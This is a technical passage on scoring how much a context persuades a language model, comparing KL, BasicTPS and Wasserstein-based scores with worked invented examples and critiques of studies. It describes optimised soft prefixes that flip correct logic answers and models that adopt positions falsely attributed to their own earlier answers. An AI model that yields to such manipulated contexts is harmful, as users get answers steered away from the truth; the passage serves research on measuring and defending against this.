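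Bounds on a missing token's probability are more informative than a single constant. The probability lies between zero and whichever is smaller, the lowest probability on the list or the total probability left over by the listed tokens. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) assigned missing answers the lowest listed probability, then repeated the analysis with zero, and found a negligible difference in its overall results. If a persuasion score changes a lot between the two bounds, the top 20 tokens aren't enough to measure it.

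### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. The next token after the prompt is then the first word of the reasoning, and its probability reveals little about the answer. The probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning z that the model might write, as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets out:

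P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(z | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, z)

There are too many possible lines of reasoning to add up their probabilities, so the researcher has to sample replies. If the true probability of an answer is p, the share of n sampled replies that give it has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and 100 samples, that is 0.05. A persuasion score depends on the difference between two such shares, which raises the standard error to about 0.07, so a context has to move the probability by roughly 0.14 to stand out clearly from chance. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Testing 600 contexts on a single query with 100 samples each would take 60,000 complete reasoning runs.

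A researcher can get more from each run by recording the probabilities of all the candidate answers at the end of the reasoning, not just the answer the model gives, and then averaging these probabilities over the runs. *STEP* (2026) reads the probabilities partway through by cutting the reasoning off, appending "Final Answer:" and rescaling the next-token probabilities over the candidates. Doing this after every step produces what *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) calls an answer-distribution trajectory, which could show where in the reasoning a context takes effect. But each reading applies only to the reasoning written so far, so one run can't replace the sum over all possible reasoning. The method also gains little if the reasoning has already settled the answer, because the probabilities at the end are then close to 0 or 1.

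Turning reasoning off makes measurement fast again, but it may measure different behaviour. Zheng and colleagues compared the two modes in Qwen3-32B, with 480 sampled choices per condition. Accounts of reliable performance pushed the model towards the less cautious action in both modes. The effect was 23.5 points larger with reasoning on, so a score taken with reasoning off would have greatly understated it.

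*Leave-one-out scoring* avoids generating new replies. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, have a model write one response to the full prompt, always taking the most probable token. They then delete a single word from the prompt and compute how probable the same response is without it. For a response of m tokens s₁ to s_m, the average log-probability under a prompt C is:

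L(C) = (1 ÷ m) Σ log P(sⱼ | C, s₁ … sⱼ₋₁)

A word's influence is the absolute difference between L with the word and L without it. The aim was to find influential words that the model classes as irrelevant when asked. These made up 9 to 68 per cent of the words whose removal changed L by at least 0.1, depending on the model and the test.

The same calculation works for a whole context and needs one extra run per context. But it measures how much a particular response depends on the context, not how the context changes the probabilities of the possible answers. Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the change. And because the formula averages over the whole response, the answer has little effect on L. If removing the context lowered the probability of a one-token answer from 0.9 to 0.1 and left the probabilities of the other 399 tokens unchanged, L would change by only 0.0055.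 A researcher could use leave-one-out scoring to pick out the contexts that affect the response most, then estimate the answer probabilities for those contexts by sampling. That selection would miss any context that affects only the final answer.

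## Scoring one context on one question

A score for one context on one question compares the model's answer probabilities with and without that context. The KL persuasion score of Du and colleagues measures how much the whole distribution changed. BasicTPS, the simplest score proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, measures how much more or less probable one chosen answer became. The two scores can therefore rank the effects of the same two contexts differently.

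Three invented contexts show where they differ. Context A is the sentence "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog". Context B is an article on Filipino nurses in Vienna, which makes the model more likely to answer English but doesn't change the probability of Tagalog. Context C is a claim about Tagalog so implausible that it makes the model more likely to answer German.

| Answer | Prior (invented) | Context A (invented) | Context B (invented) | Context C (invented) |
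|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| French | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Tagalog | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

German stays the most probable answer in every column, so a count of changed answers would record no effect for any of the three.

### The KL persuasion score

Du and colleagues define the persuasion score of a context c on a query q as the KL divergence of the context-conditional distribution from the reference distribution:

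KL score = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) ÷ p(a | q)]

For each answer a, the researcher divides its probability with the context by its probability without it, takes the natural logarithm, multiplies by the probability with the context, and then adds up the results for all answers. Under context A, German's ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 0.67. Its logarithm is −0.405, and multiplying by 0.60 gives −0.243. The probabilities of English and French don't change, so their ratios are 1 and their terms are 0. Tagalog's ratio is 16, its logarithm is 2.773, and multiplying by 0.32 gives 0.887. The total is 0.644 nats. The same steps give 0.438 for context B and 0.039 for context C.

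Answers that lose probability contribute negative terms, but the total is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. The negated score is the sum of p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | q) ÷ p(a | c, q)]. By the inequality, this is at most the sum of p(a | q) − p(a | c, q), which is 1 − 1 = 0. The score equals zero only when the context leaves every probability unchanged.

A nat is easier to interpret as a unit of evidence. Suppose an observer sees only the model's replies and wants to know whether the model was given the context along with the query. The log ratio for each reply measures how strongly that reply suggests the context was present, and the KL score is the average log ratio when it was. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes log 20, or about 3.0 nats, so the observer would need roughly 5 replies for context A, 7 for context B and 78 for context C.

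The score depends on the reference distribution. In the formal definition, the reference is p(a | q), the model's average answer distribution over all contexts, weighted by each context's probability. Du and colleagues call the score a half-pointwise mutual information because it fixes one context and averages over the answers. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same score as comparing the answers before and after the context, which makes the reference the prior, the model's answer distribution without the context. The Austria figures use the prior.

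### What the KL score leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues object that the KL score does not show the direction of a change. Suppose a model gives each of four answer options a probability of 0.25. A context that raises the probability of option 1 to 1 has a KL score of log 4, or 1.386, and so does a context that raises the probability of option 2 to 1. A researcher who wants to know whether the contexts promote option 1 therefore can't tell from the scores which one raised its probability to 1 and which one lowered it to 0.

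A high KL score also doesn't mean that the context made the model more certain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p × log p, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1.386 when four answers are equally likely. The invented prior has an entropy of 0.428. Context A, which has the highest KL score, makes the model less certain. It raises the entropy to 0.926 because most of the probability is now split between German and Tagalog. Context C, which has the lowest KL score, lowers the entropy to 0.168, so the model becomes more certain.

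The KL score and the fall in entropy are easy to confuse because they are sometimes equal. They are equal when all answers start out equally likely, as in the multiple-choice example. Their averages over contexts are also equal under certain conditions. For one context and an uneven prior, they can move in opposite directions.

The KL score also gives a lot of weight to answers that were improbable without the context. Contexts A and B both move 0.30 of probability from German to one other answer. Context A scores almost 50% higher than B because it raises Tagalog, which started at 0.02, while B raises English, which started at 0.05. The difference can be much larger. With only two possible answers, raising one from 0.0001 to 0.1 scores 0.596, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 scores 0.020. The first score is 29 times the second, although the probability rises by about 0.1 in both cases.

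This weighting may help a developer detect when a planted document has introduced an answer the model would almost never have given. But it would mislead someone who wants to know how many users will receive a different answer, because both changes affect about 1 user in 10.

For the same reason, the floor chosen for a missing token can greatly affect the score. If the answer's true starting probability is 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the score rises from 0.596 to 0.826, and 100 sampled replies are too few to distinguish between those two probabilities.

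The score also depends on the order of the two distributions, so a context that removes an unlikely answer gets a much lower score than one that introduces it. If the answer's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the score is 0.105, less than a fifth of the score for a rise from 0.0001 to 0.1.

Contexts that confirm the model's existing answer get low scores for a similar reason. A context that made the model certain of an answer would score −log p(a | q), which depends only on the answer's starting probability. This is 3.912 for Tagalog and 0.105 for German. A perfectly convincing document stating that Austria's official language is German would therefore score less than a quarter as much as context B. Ranking documents by KL score will put unexpected claims near the top and confirmations near the bottom, whatever their quality.

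### BasicTPS

BasicTPS is the change in the probability of a target answer t:

BasicTPS = p(t | c, q) − p(t | q)

Nguyen and colleagues derive the formula above from a more general idea. They measure how far the model's answer distribution is from the target answer, with and without the context. The score is the distance without the context minus the distance with it. In BasicTPS, the distance is the total probability that would have to move from other answers to the target, which is 1 − p when the target has probability p. Subtracting the two distances gives the formula. Other versions can treat some wrong answers as closer to the target than others.

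The score runs from −1, when the context takes the target from certain to impossible, to +1, when the context takes it from impossible to certain. In the multiple-choice example, with option 1 as the target, the context that promotes option 1 scores +0.75 and the context that promotes option 2 scores −0.25. BasicTPS therefore distinguishes two contexts that have the same KL score.

If the system draws its replies at random from the distribution, a BasicTPS of 0.30 means that 30 more users in 100 receive the target answer. Converting a KL score of 0.644 into a number of users requires the probabilities it was computed from.

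The score depends on the target, as the Austria example shows:

| Target answer | Context A (invented) | Context B (invented) | Context C (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.07 |
| English | 0 | +0.30 | −0.04 |
| French | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Tagalog | +0.30 | 0 | −0.01 |

Each column adds up to zero because one answer can gain only the probability that others lose, so any context that changes the distribution has a positive score towards at least one answer. Researchers therefore have to choose the target before seeing the results, since otherwise they can always find one that the context "promoted".

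Some contexts have no obvious target answer. For example, Du and colleagues use negated sentences that rule out one answer without proposing another, such as a statement that a city is not the capital. The researcher can take the denied answer as the target and expect a negative score. An irrelevant text has no natural target, so the KL score is easier to justify.

Context B shows the main weakness of BasicTPS. Its score towards Tagalog is 0, the same as for a text that had no effect on the model. Yet it cut German from 0.90 to 0.60, and the KL score recorded a substantial change. Reporting both scores avoids the problem:

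| Measure | Context A (invented) | Context B (invented) | Context C (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the top answer change? | No | No | No |
| KL score, in nats | 0.644 | 0.438 | 0.039 |
| BasicTPS towards Tagalog | +0.30 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Change in entropy | +0.498 | +0.429 | −0.260 |

### Measuring the gain and the loss separately

Another solution is to apply the same subtraction to two answers, the one the context argues for and the one the model originally preferred. Wang and Koch did this with 78 moral dilemmas and eight models. The models answered each dilemma on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer option A) to 7 (strongly prefer option B). The researchers then asked again, adding a reminder of the model's earlier answer and a one- or two-sentence argument for a position on the other side of the scale. They recorded the changes in the probability of that position (its BasicTPS) and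 of the model's original answer.

The *transfer ratio* compares the two:

transfer ratio = average gain in the target ÷ average size of the change in the original answer

A ratio near 1 suggests that the probability lost by the original answer went to the target. If the ratio is near 0, the original answer lost probability but the target gained little or none of it. In the invented Austria example, where the target is Tagalog, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 1 for context A and 0 ÷ 0.30 = 0 for context B. The ratio isn't useful for context C, which raised the probability of German.

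Over all distances, the ratio ranged from 0.11 for GPT-4o to 0.48 for Qwen-3.7-Max, so in every model the target gained on average less than half of what the original answer lost. The ratio depended on the distance between the model's answer and the position in the argument, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. That model's probabilities come from 20 sampled replies per prompt.

| Steps between original answer and target | Gain in target | Loss in original answer | Transfer ratio |
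|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.291 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.542 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.389 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.345 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.256 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.00 |

At four steps, the original answer lost more than a third of the available probability, but the arguments would seem to have had no effect if judged by BasicTPS alone. Some of this probability went to positions between the original answer and the target. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average answer still moved 12 per cent of the way to the target at four steps or more, compared with 46 per cent at one or two steps.

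Wang and Koch compare this pattern to the social psychology finding that people accept views close to their own and reject distant ones. They write that every model puts almost no probability on the target beyond a certain distance, but their figures don't support this for all eight models. At a distance of four steps, the target's probability still rose by 0.156 in Qwen-3.7-Max and by 0.163 in DeepSeek-V3.2, which was DeepSeek's largest gain at the distances reported. In Qwen-2.5, the average answer moved about 40 per cent of the way to the target whether the target was near or far.

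The pattern could also arise if the arguments for distant positions were weaker. To test this, the researchers had a model rate every argument for persuasiveness, clarity and fit to its target, without giving it the distance. Adjusting for these ratings and for length and sentiment changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19 per cent. The effect may be specific to moral questions, since four of the models showed no consistent relation between distance and gain on 17 factual questions, but that is too few questions to settle the matter.

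The baseline prompt did not contain the reminder of the earlier answer, so the recorded changes combine the effects of the reminder and the argument. The transfer ratio is also unstable when the loss is small. For GPT-4o at two steps, the study's appendix reports a gain of 0.196 and a loss of 0.048 over 17 trials, a ratio of 4.10, while the main text reports 58 per cent. The ratio can exceed 1 because the target can also take probability from other positions. But a ratio of 4 mainly reflects the small denominator, so the gain and the loss are more informative than their ratio.

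In their second experiment, Wang and Koch kept the suggested position the same and changed whose it was said to be. They told the model that the position was its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's, and counted how often the suggested position became more probable than the model's true original answer. For GPT-4o this happened in 91.0 per cent of trials when the position was presented as its own, 44.1 per cent when it was presented as the user's and 17.2 per cent when it was presented as another AI's. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 13.2, 10.7 and 7.9 per cent.

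The wording of the attribution accounted for much of this. In another test on four models, dropping "your" from "your previous answer" significantly reduced the effect, while dropping "Note that" did not. The new answers were also fairly durable. When the researchers presented an argument for the model's true original answer, the suggested position still prevailed in 26 per cent of the affected trials for GPT-4o and 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

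The third experiment placed the model in a discussion with three other copies of itself, each arguing for or against its first answer. Phi-4's confidence in its first answer changed by +0.25 when all three supported it, by −0.36 when all three opposed it, and by intermediate amounts when they were split. GPT-4o's confidence rose by 0.13 with three supporters and by 0.27 with one supporter and two opponents. It fell only when all three opposed the answer, by 0.15. The rise under partial opposition may have occurred because the final prompt repeated the model's first answer and its justification. The main results cover only the first answer, so they don't show whether the probability that GPT-4o lost went to the position its opponents supported.

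### Choosing a scale

BasicTPS subtracts probabilities, so a rise of 0.10 counts the same wherever it starts. Other scales weight the same rise differently and can change which context looks stronger. Suppose one context raises its target from 0.02 to 0.32, and another raises a different target from 0.80 to 0.95. BasicTPS scores the first context higher, at 0.30 against 0.15, but a scale that measures the share of the remaining distance to 1 scores the second higher, at 75% against about 31%.

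| Scale | From 0.02 to 0.32 | From 0.80 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Difference in log-odds | 3.14 | 1.56 |
| Share of the available room | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The first context raises the odds from 1 to 49 to about 1 to 2, multiplying them by 23. The second raises them from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, multiplying them by 4.75. The share of the available room is the rise in probability divided by the largest possible rise. The first target gained 0.30 of a possible 0.98, and the second gained 0.15 of a possible 0.20. The first context therefore had about twice the effect of the second when measured by the change in probability or log-odds, but less than half the effect when measured by the share of the available room.

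The difference in probability is the right scale for predicting how many replies will change, but the same effect on the model's scores changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 2 to the score of one answer raises its log-odds by 2, whatever its starting probability. An answer that starts at 0.50 then rises to 0.88, a gain of 0.38. An answer that starts at 0.02 gains only 0.11, rising to 0.13, and one that starts at 0.90 gains 0.085, rising to 0.985. On the probability scale, a query with two nearly tied answers therefore looks easy to sway, even if the context shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every query.

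Log-odds remove this effect, so they are better for comparing how strongly a context affects the answers to different queries. However, they can make negligible changes look large. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6 to its log-odds, more than raising it from 0.02 to 0.32 does, yet almost every user would still get the same reply.

Dividing a rise in probability by the most it could have risen (one minus the starting probability) suits contexts that support an answer the model already favours, because it measures how much of the remaining doubt they removed. This score is unreliable near certainty, where a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 covers half the available room but could easily result from random error. A fall needs a different denominator, the starting probability, because that is the most the probability can fall.

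The scale also affects comparisons between models. In Wang and Koch's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its preferred answer a probability of about 0.98 on average, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 0.69. A loss of 0.30 from those averages would remove 31 per cent of Claude's confidence and 43 per cent of DeepSeek's, but a ranking by raw loss would treat the two models as equal.

A researcher should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results and report both the starting and final probabilities. Readers can then calculate the score on other scales, which they can't do from the difference alone.

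### Can the starting point predict the shift?

If a context shifted the log-odds by the same amount on every query, that one number would describe its effect on all of them. A researcher could measure the shift on a few queries and use it to predict the context's effect on the rest from their log-odds without the context. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) tested this idea on logic problems with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

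The problems were syllogisms, such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P". In one task the model judged whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and in the other whether all three statements could be true together. Chen tried to change correct answers from "valid" to "invalid" and from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable". Neither change can ever be a reasonable response to new information, since a conclusion that follows from two premises still follows when more are added.

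Chen used *soft prefixes* as contexts instead of sentences. These are lists of numbers, in the form in which the model receives words, added before the full prompt. An optimisation procedure adjusted the numbers to push the model towards the chosen answer, without changing the model. In Qwen3.6, the prefixes changed 72 to 90 per cent of the targeted correct answers on problems with logical forms that the procedure had not used.

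A control shows that that figure is weak evidence of what the prefixes do. Chen added a fixed bonus of 2 to the model's score for the target answer, without any prefix. This changed 75.0 per cent of the "unsatisfiable" answers and 78.3 per cent of the "valid" ones. It did no damage to the other problems, because their correct answer was already the target. A high rate of changed answers with little damage elsewhere could therefore reflect a general preference for one answer.

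To find out whether the prefixes also acted like a fixed bonus, Chen looked at the margin, the score of the target answer minus the score of the original answer. If M₀ is the margin without the prefix, the simplest prediction of the margin with it is:

predicted margin = M₀ + b

Here b is the same for every problem. A more flexible version multiplies M₀ by a second constant:

predicted margin = a × M₀ + b

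This is the straight-line relation that *When Irrelevant Text Matters* reported for models that take images and text. Chen also fitted separate values of a and b for the targeted problems and the others. For each of 384 prefixes, Chen estimated the constants on one set of problems and tested the predictions on another. Chen scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than using the average margin of the test problems.

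| Model | One shift for all problems: R² | Separate lines for the two groups: R² | Separate lines, targeted problems only: R² | Changed answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.87 | 0.38 to 0.67 | 90 to 98% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −3.62 to −0.07 | 0.55 to 0.76 | −0.18 to 0.13 | 80 to 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | −12.24 to −5.95 | 0.20 to 0.41 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 58 to 90% |

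The ranges cover the two tasks and two answer formats, using the median prefix in each. The last column covers the targeted problems and the separate-lines version, and shows how often the prediction of whether the answer would change was correct.

A single shift described nearly all of a prefix's effect on Gemma, but it described the effect on the two Qwen models very poorly. For the Qwen models, separate lines helped only when the test covered both groups of problems. The overall R² is a lenient test because a formula can score well just by telling the two groups apart. Among the targeted problems, a Qwen model's starting margin was almost useless for predicting how far its margin would move.

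Chen notes that the formulas often predicted which Qwen answers would change but couldn't predict the final margins. This is weaker evidence for the formulas than it appears, because the prefixes changed 72 to 90 per cent of the targeted answers in Qwen3.6. Predicting a change every time would have been right about as often.

The contrast between Gemma and Qwen is also based on few problems, since each test set contained only six targeted logical forms. When Chen repeated the experiment with Gemma and Qwen3.6 on four other divisions of the problems, Gemma's overall fit was better in every comparison. On the targeted problems, its advantage was clear for satisfiability but not for validity.

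A persuasion score measured on one query may therefore poorly predict the same context's effect on another, even on the log-odds scale and when both queries start from the same margin. The error might be tolerable in Gemma, but in the Qwen models a researcher would have to measure each query separately. Ordinary text could behave differently from optimised prefixes. When Chen searched for short, neutral phrases that would change Qwen3.6's answers, the best ones changed up to 12.5 per cent of the targeted answers on the search problems and none on the test problems.

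## When some answers are closer to the target than others

BasicTPS treats every answer except the target as equally wrong. This works for a question about a country's official language, but not for a request to rate a film from 0 to 9. If a glowing review moves a model's rating from 3 to 8 and the target is 9, BasicTPS is zero, because the probability of 9 hasn't changed. The general targeted persuasion score (TPS) of Nguyen and colleagues also counts movement toward the target.

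### The cheapest way to move probability

The researcher chooses a *target distribution*, which is the distribution the model would have if the context succeeded completely, and a *cost function* c(x, y), the cost of moving one unit of probability from answer x to answer y. The *Wasserstein distance* is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another:

W(p, σ) = min Σ γ(x, y) × c(x, y)

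Here p is the model's distribution, σ is the target distribution, and γ(x, y) is the amount of probability that moves from answer x to answer y. The amounts leaving each answer must add up to its probability under p, and the amounts arriving at each answer must add up to its probability under σ.

Several plans can meet these conditions. In an invented example, a model gives probability 0.5 to each of the ratings 3 and 8, and the target distribution gives 0.5 to each of 4 and 9. If the distance between two ratings is their difference divided by 9, moving the probability from 3 to 4 and from 8 to 9 gives an average distance of 0.11, while moving it from 3 to 9 and from 8 to 4 gives 0.56. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance any plan can achieve, which here is 0.11.

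As with BasicTPS, the score is the distance without the context minus the distance with it:

TPS = W(prior, target) − W(context-conditional, target)

When the target distribution puts probability 1 on a single answer t, only one plan is possible, because everything has to move to t. There is nothing to optimise, and the distance is the average cost of reaching t:

W(p, t) = Σ p(a) × c(a, t)

BasicTPS is the case where moving to the target costs 1 from any other answer, so the distance is 1 − p(t).

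The cost function printed in the paper has its arguments reversed. It equals 1 when x is the target and y is not, and 0 otherwise. The Wasserstein formula moves probability from x to y, and here y is always the target, so the printed function would make every score 0. The paper's prose describes the correct version, a cost of 1 for moving from another answer to the target. The paper's example scores of 0.75 and −0.25 also match the prose, so this looks like a misprint.

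### Ratings on a scale

For ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues define the distance between two ratings as their difference divided by 9, the largest possible difference. If a review moves a model's main rating of a film from 3 to 7 and the target is 9, the distance between the main rating and the target falls from 6/9 to 2/9.

| Rating | Probability without the review (invented) | Probability with the review (invented) | Cost of moving to 9 |
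|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 6/9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4/9 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 2/9 |

The distance without the review is 0.7 × 6/9 + 0.3 × 4/9 = 0.60. With the review it is 0.7 × 2/9 + 0.3 × 4/9 = 0.29, so the distance-based score is 0.31. BasicTPS is 0 because the model never gives a 9, with or without the review.

When the target is at either end of the scale, the score depends only on the average rating. The distance to 9 is 9 minus the average rating, divided by 9, so the score towards 9 is the change in the average divided by 9. In the example the average rises from 3.6 to 6.4, which gives a score of 2.8 ÷ 9, or 0.31. If the model always replies 5 without a review, and a divisive review splits its replies evenly between 1 and 9, the average stays at 5 and the score is 0 towards either end, although half the replies are now 9s. BasicTPS towards 9 would be +0.50, so both scores are worth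 reporting.

KL divergence is a poor substitute here because it ignores the order of the answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a survey in which everyone answers "A great deal". One model always answers "A fair amount" and another always answers "Not at all". The KL divergence from the public's answers is the same for both models, but the Wasserstein distance is smaller for the first.

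Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, has the same limitation. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) computes a model's "belief" as its average answer on a scale, but measures persuasion by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answer distributions before and after the argument. In the invented film example, this divergence is 0.49 nats, and it would still be 0.49 if the review had moved the rating from 3 to only 4.

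A target can also be a whole distribution, such as the ratings that human viewers gave the film. On a numerical scale, the researcher still doesn't need to search for the cheapest plan. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' answers with human survey responses on a scale from 1 to 10, uses a shortcut. With F(k) for the probability of an answer of k or lower, the distance is:

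W(P, Q) = (1 ÷ 9) Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

In the earlier example with ratings of 3 and 8 against 4 and 9, the cumulative probabilities differ by 0.5 at k = 3 and again at k = 8, which gives 1/9, or 0.11, as before.

All these calculations treat each step on the scale as the same size by convention, but *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the gaps between ordered categories need not be equal. The problem is greater for verbal scales, where the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be smaller than the step from "disagree" to "agree". A researcher with reason to think the steps are unequal can assign them different sizes in advance.

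### Replies that aren't on the scale

A model asked for a rating may refuse, or begin with a word instead of a number. The paper's cost function assigns zero cost to moving probability between such replies and any rating, so a refusal counts the same as the target answer.

Suppose all the probability is on a rating of 3, and a context then makes the model refuse half the time.

| Target | Distance without the context (invented) | Distance with the context (invented) | Score |
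|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | +0.17 |

The context appears to push the model towards the top and the bottom of the scale at once, even though the model only ever gives a rating of 3, so it would be meaningless to read the two scores as a change in the average rating.

Because of the free moves, the Wasserstein distance is also no longer a distance in the strict sense. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that it is one by relying on the *triangle inequality*, which requires that a detour never costs less than the direct route. Under the printed costs, moving from 3 to 9 costs 0.67, but moving from 3 to a refusal and then to 9 costs nothing.

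A better method is to report the off-scale probability separately, with and without the context, and to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 before computing the score. In the example, the off-scale probability rises from 0 to 0.5 and both scores become 0. Santurkar and colleagues did much the same with opinion surveys, leaving "Refused" out of the Wasserstein distance and comparing the refusal rates of models and people separately. If the last option was a hedge such as "About the same", they gave it the average value of the other options.

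Rescaling can still mislead if refusals replace some answers more than others. Suppose a model rates a film 2 half the time and 8 half the time, and a context makes it refuse whenever it would have answered 2. After rescaling, all the probability is on 8 and the score towards 9 is +0.33, though the context hasn't raised any rating. A reader could detect this from the off-scale share of 0.5.

### Distances between meanings

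Most answers aren't numbers. For these, Nguyen and colleagues suggest computing the cost from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent the meaning of a text. The cost is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

They tested this on 100 words with four senses each in WordNet, a dictionary database. The model had to choose one of four definitions for each word. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each sense, each used as a context meant to move the model to that sense. For example, "The batter scored a run in the fifth inning" should favour the baseball definition of "run".

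The score towards the intended sense was significantly above zero for 369 of the 400 senses. Many of the lowest scores probably belong to senses the model already preferred without any context, which left little room for an increase. For example, "a licensed medical practitioner" for "doctor" and "a male parent" for "father" each gained only 0.002. The model almost certainly preferred these definitions from the start, since the other three definitions of each word gained at least 0.8 when a sentence used the word in that sense.

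A few sentences moved the model the wrong way. For "so", the definition "in the way indicated" lost 0.184 on average when the sentence was meant to support it. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that scores towards the unintended senses were always significantly below zero. The lost probability must have gone to one of the other three definitions or to a reply outside the four options.

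Nguyen and colleagues also compared the distance-based score with BasicTPS. For "run", the model initially put 93 per cent of its probability on moving fast on foot. BasicTPS was high for each of the other three senses, whereas the distance-based score was lower for senses whose embeddings were closer to that of the original sense. Across the 100 words, the gap between the two scores had a rank correlation of −0.96 with the distance between senses. This is almost mathematically guaranteed, because when a context moves nearly all the probability from one sense to another, BasicTPS is about 1 and the distance-based score is about equal to the distance between the two senses. The correlation confirms that the score uses the embedding distances, but it isn't evidence that those distances are sensible.

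The results for individual words are more informative:

| Word | Intended sense | BasicTPS | Distance-based TPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| total | determine the sum of | 0.348 | 0.920 |
| tape | memory device, a coated plastic strip | 0.996 | 0.599 |
| tape | measuring instrument, a marked strip | 0.987 | −0.004 |
| die | stop operating or functioning | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| die | pass from physical life | 0.997 | 0.027 |

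The distance-based score works as it should for "total". The intended definition gained only 0.348 in probability, but much of the remaining probability presumably went to "add up in number or quantity", which means nearly the same thing but doesn't count toward BasicTPS.

For "tape", the model apparently started from "a recording made on magnetic tape". The sentences about measuring tapes changed its choice almost completely, yet the distance-based score is about zero because the embedding model placed a measuring tape very close to a recording. It placed the memory device further away, though that sense is much closer in meaning to a recording. For "die", the model seems to have started from "cut or shape with a die", and the embeddings for dying and cutting metal were almost identical.

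A low score can therefore mean that the context had little effect or that the embedding model can't tell two answers apart. Researchers can distinguish these cases by publishing BasicTPS and the table of costs alongside the score, and by repeating the calculation with a second embedding model. If there are only a few answers, having people set the costs may be simpler. For a question like what Austria's official language is, it isn't clear that any wrong answer is closer to the right one than another, so BasicTPS is safer.

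### Film reviews in the prompt

Nguyen and colleagues used the rating version of the score to study how models combine several pieces of evidence. They took 1,000 films from a set of IMDb reviews, had ChatGPT write positive and negative reviews of them, and placed one to ten of these new reviews before a request to rate the film. They mainly used Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 7B; all three models are from 2024.

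In the first experiment, films with an average rating above 4.5 before any review received negative reviews, with 0 as the target. Films below 4.5 received positive reviews, with 9 as the target. With only a few reviews, negative reviews scored higher than positive ones. Adding more reviews raised the positive score slightly but barely changed the negative score, so the gap closed. Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern.

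Nguyen and colleagues read this as a sign that small amounts of negative text are more persuasive than small amounts of positive text. But the two kinds of review were tested on different films, whose starting ratings may have been at different distances from the target. A film that starts at 7 can score up to 0.78 for moving towards 0, while a film that starts at 4 can score only up to 0.56 for moving towards 9. If both kinds of review moved ratings half the available distance, the negative ones would score 0.39 and the positive ones 0.28. This difference could explain some of the gap seen with few reviews, but not why the gap closed as more were added. Giving both kinds of review to the same films, and reporting movement as a share of the available distance, would help to settle this.

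It is also unclear where the scale starts. The paper describes ratings from 0 to 9, but the prompt in its appendix gives the range as 1 to 9. If the researchers used that prompt, a model that followed it could never give the target answer of 0, which would have lowered the scores of negative reviews slightly. The paper also doesn't report how much probability the models gave to answers off the scale. If a film is unfamiliar, a model might begin its answer with a word when given no reviews and with a digit when given some, and the printed cost function would count that change as movement away from the target.

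Mixed sets of reviews, in which about two thirds agreed with the target and one third opposed it, had lower scores than uniform sets. In small sets, a few negative reviews among positive ones reduced the score much more than a few positive reviews among negative ones. This difference shrank as the sets grew.

A second experiment compared the score of a set of four to ten reviews with the average score of the same reviews given one at a time. For uniform sets, the two were about equal. For mixed sets, they rose together, but with a slope greater than 1. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that contrary reviews have less influence when grouped with other reviews than when given alone, and they found the same in Llama and Gemma. However, they always placed the contrary reviews in the middle of the set, and their third experiment suggests that such reviews matter least there, so position may partly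 explain the lower influence.

### Where the one bad review stands

The third experiment used nine positive reviews and one negative review for each film. The researchers kept the positive reviews in the same order, put the negative one in each of the ten possible positions, and computed the score towards 9 for each version. Earlier work had found that models retrieving information from long prompts overlooked what was in the middle, and the researchers wanted to know whether this "lost in the middle" effect would appear here too.

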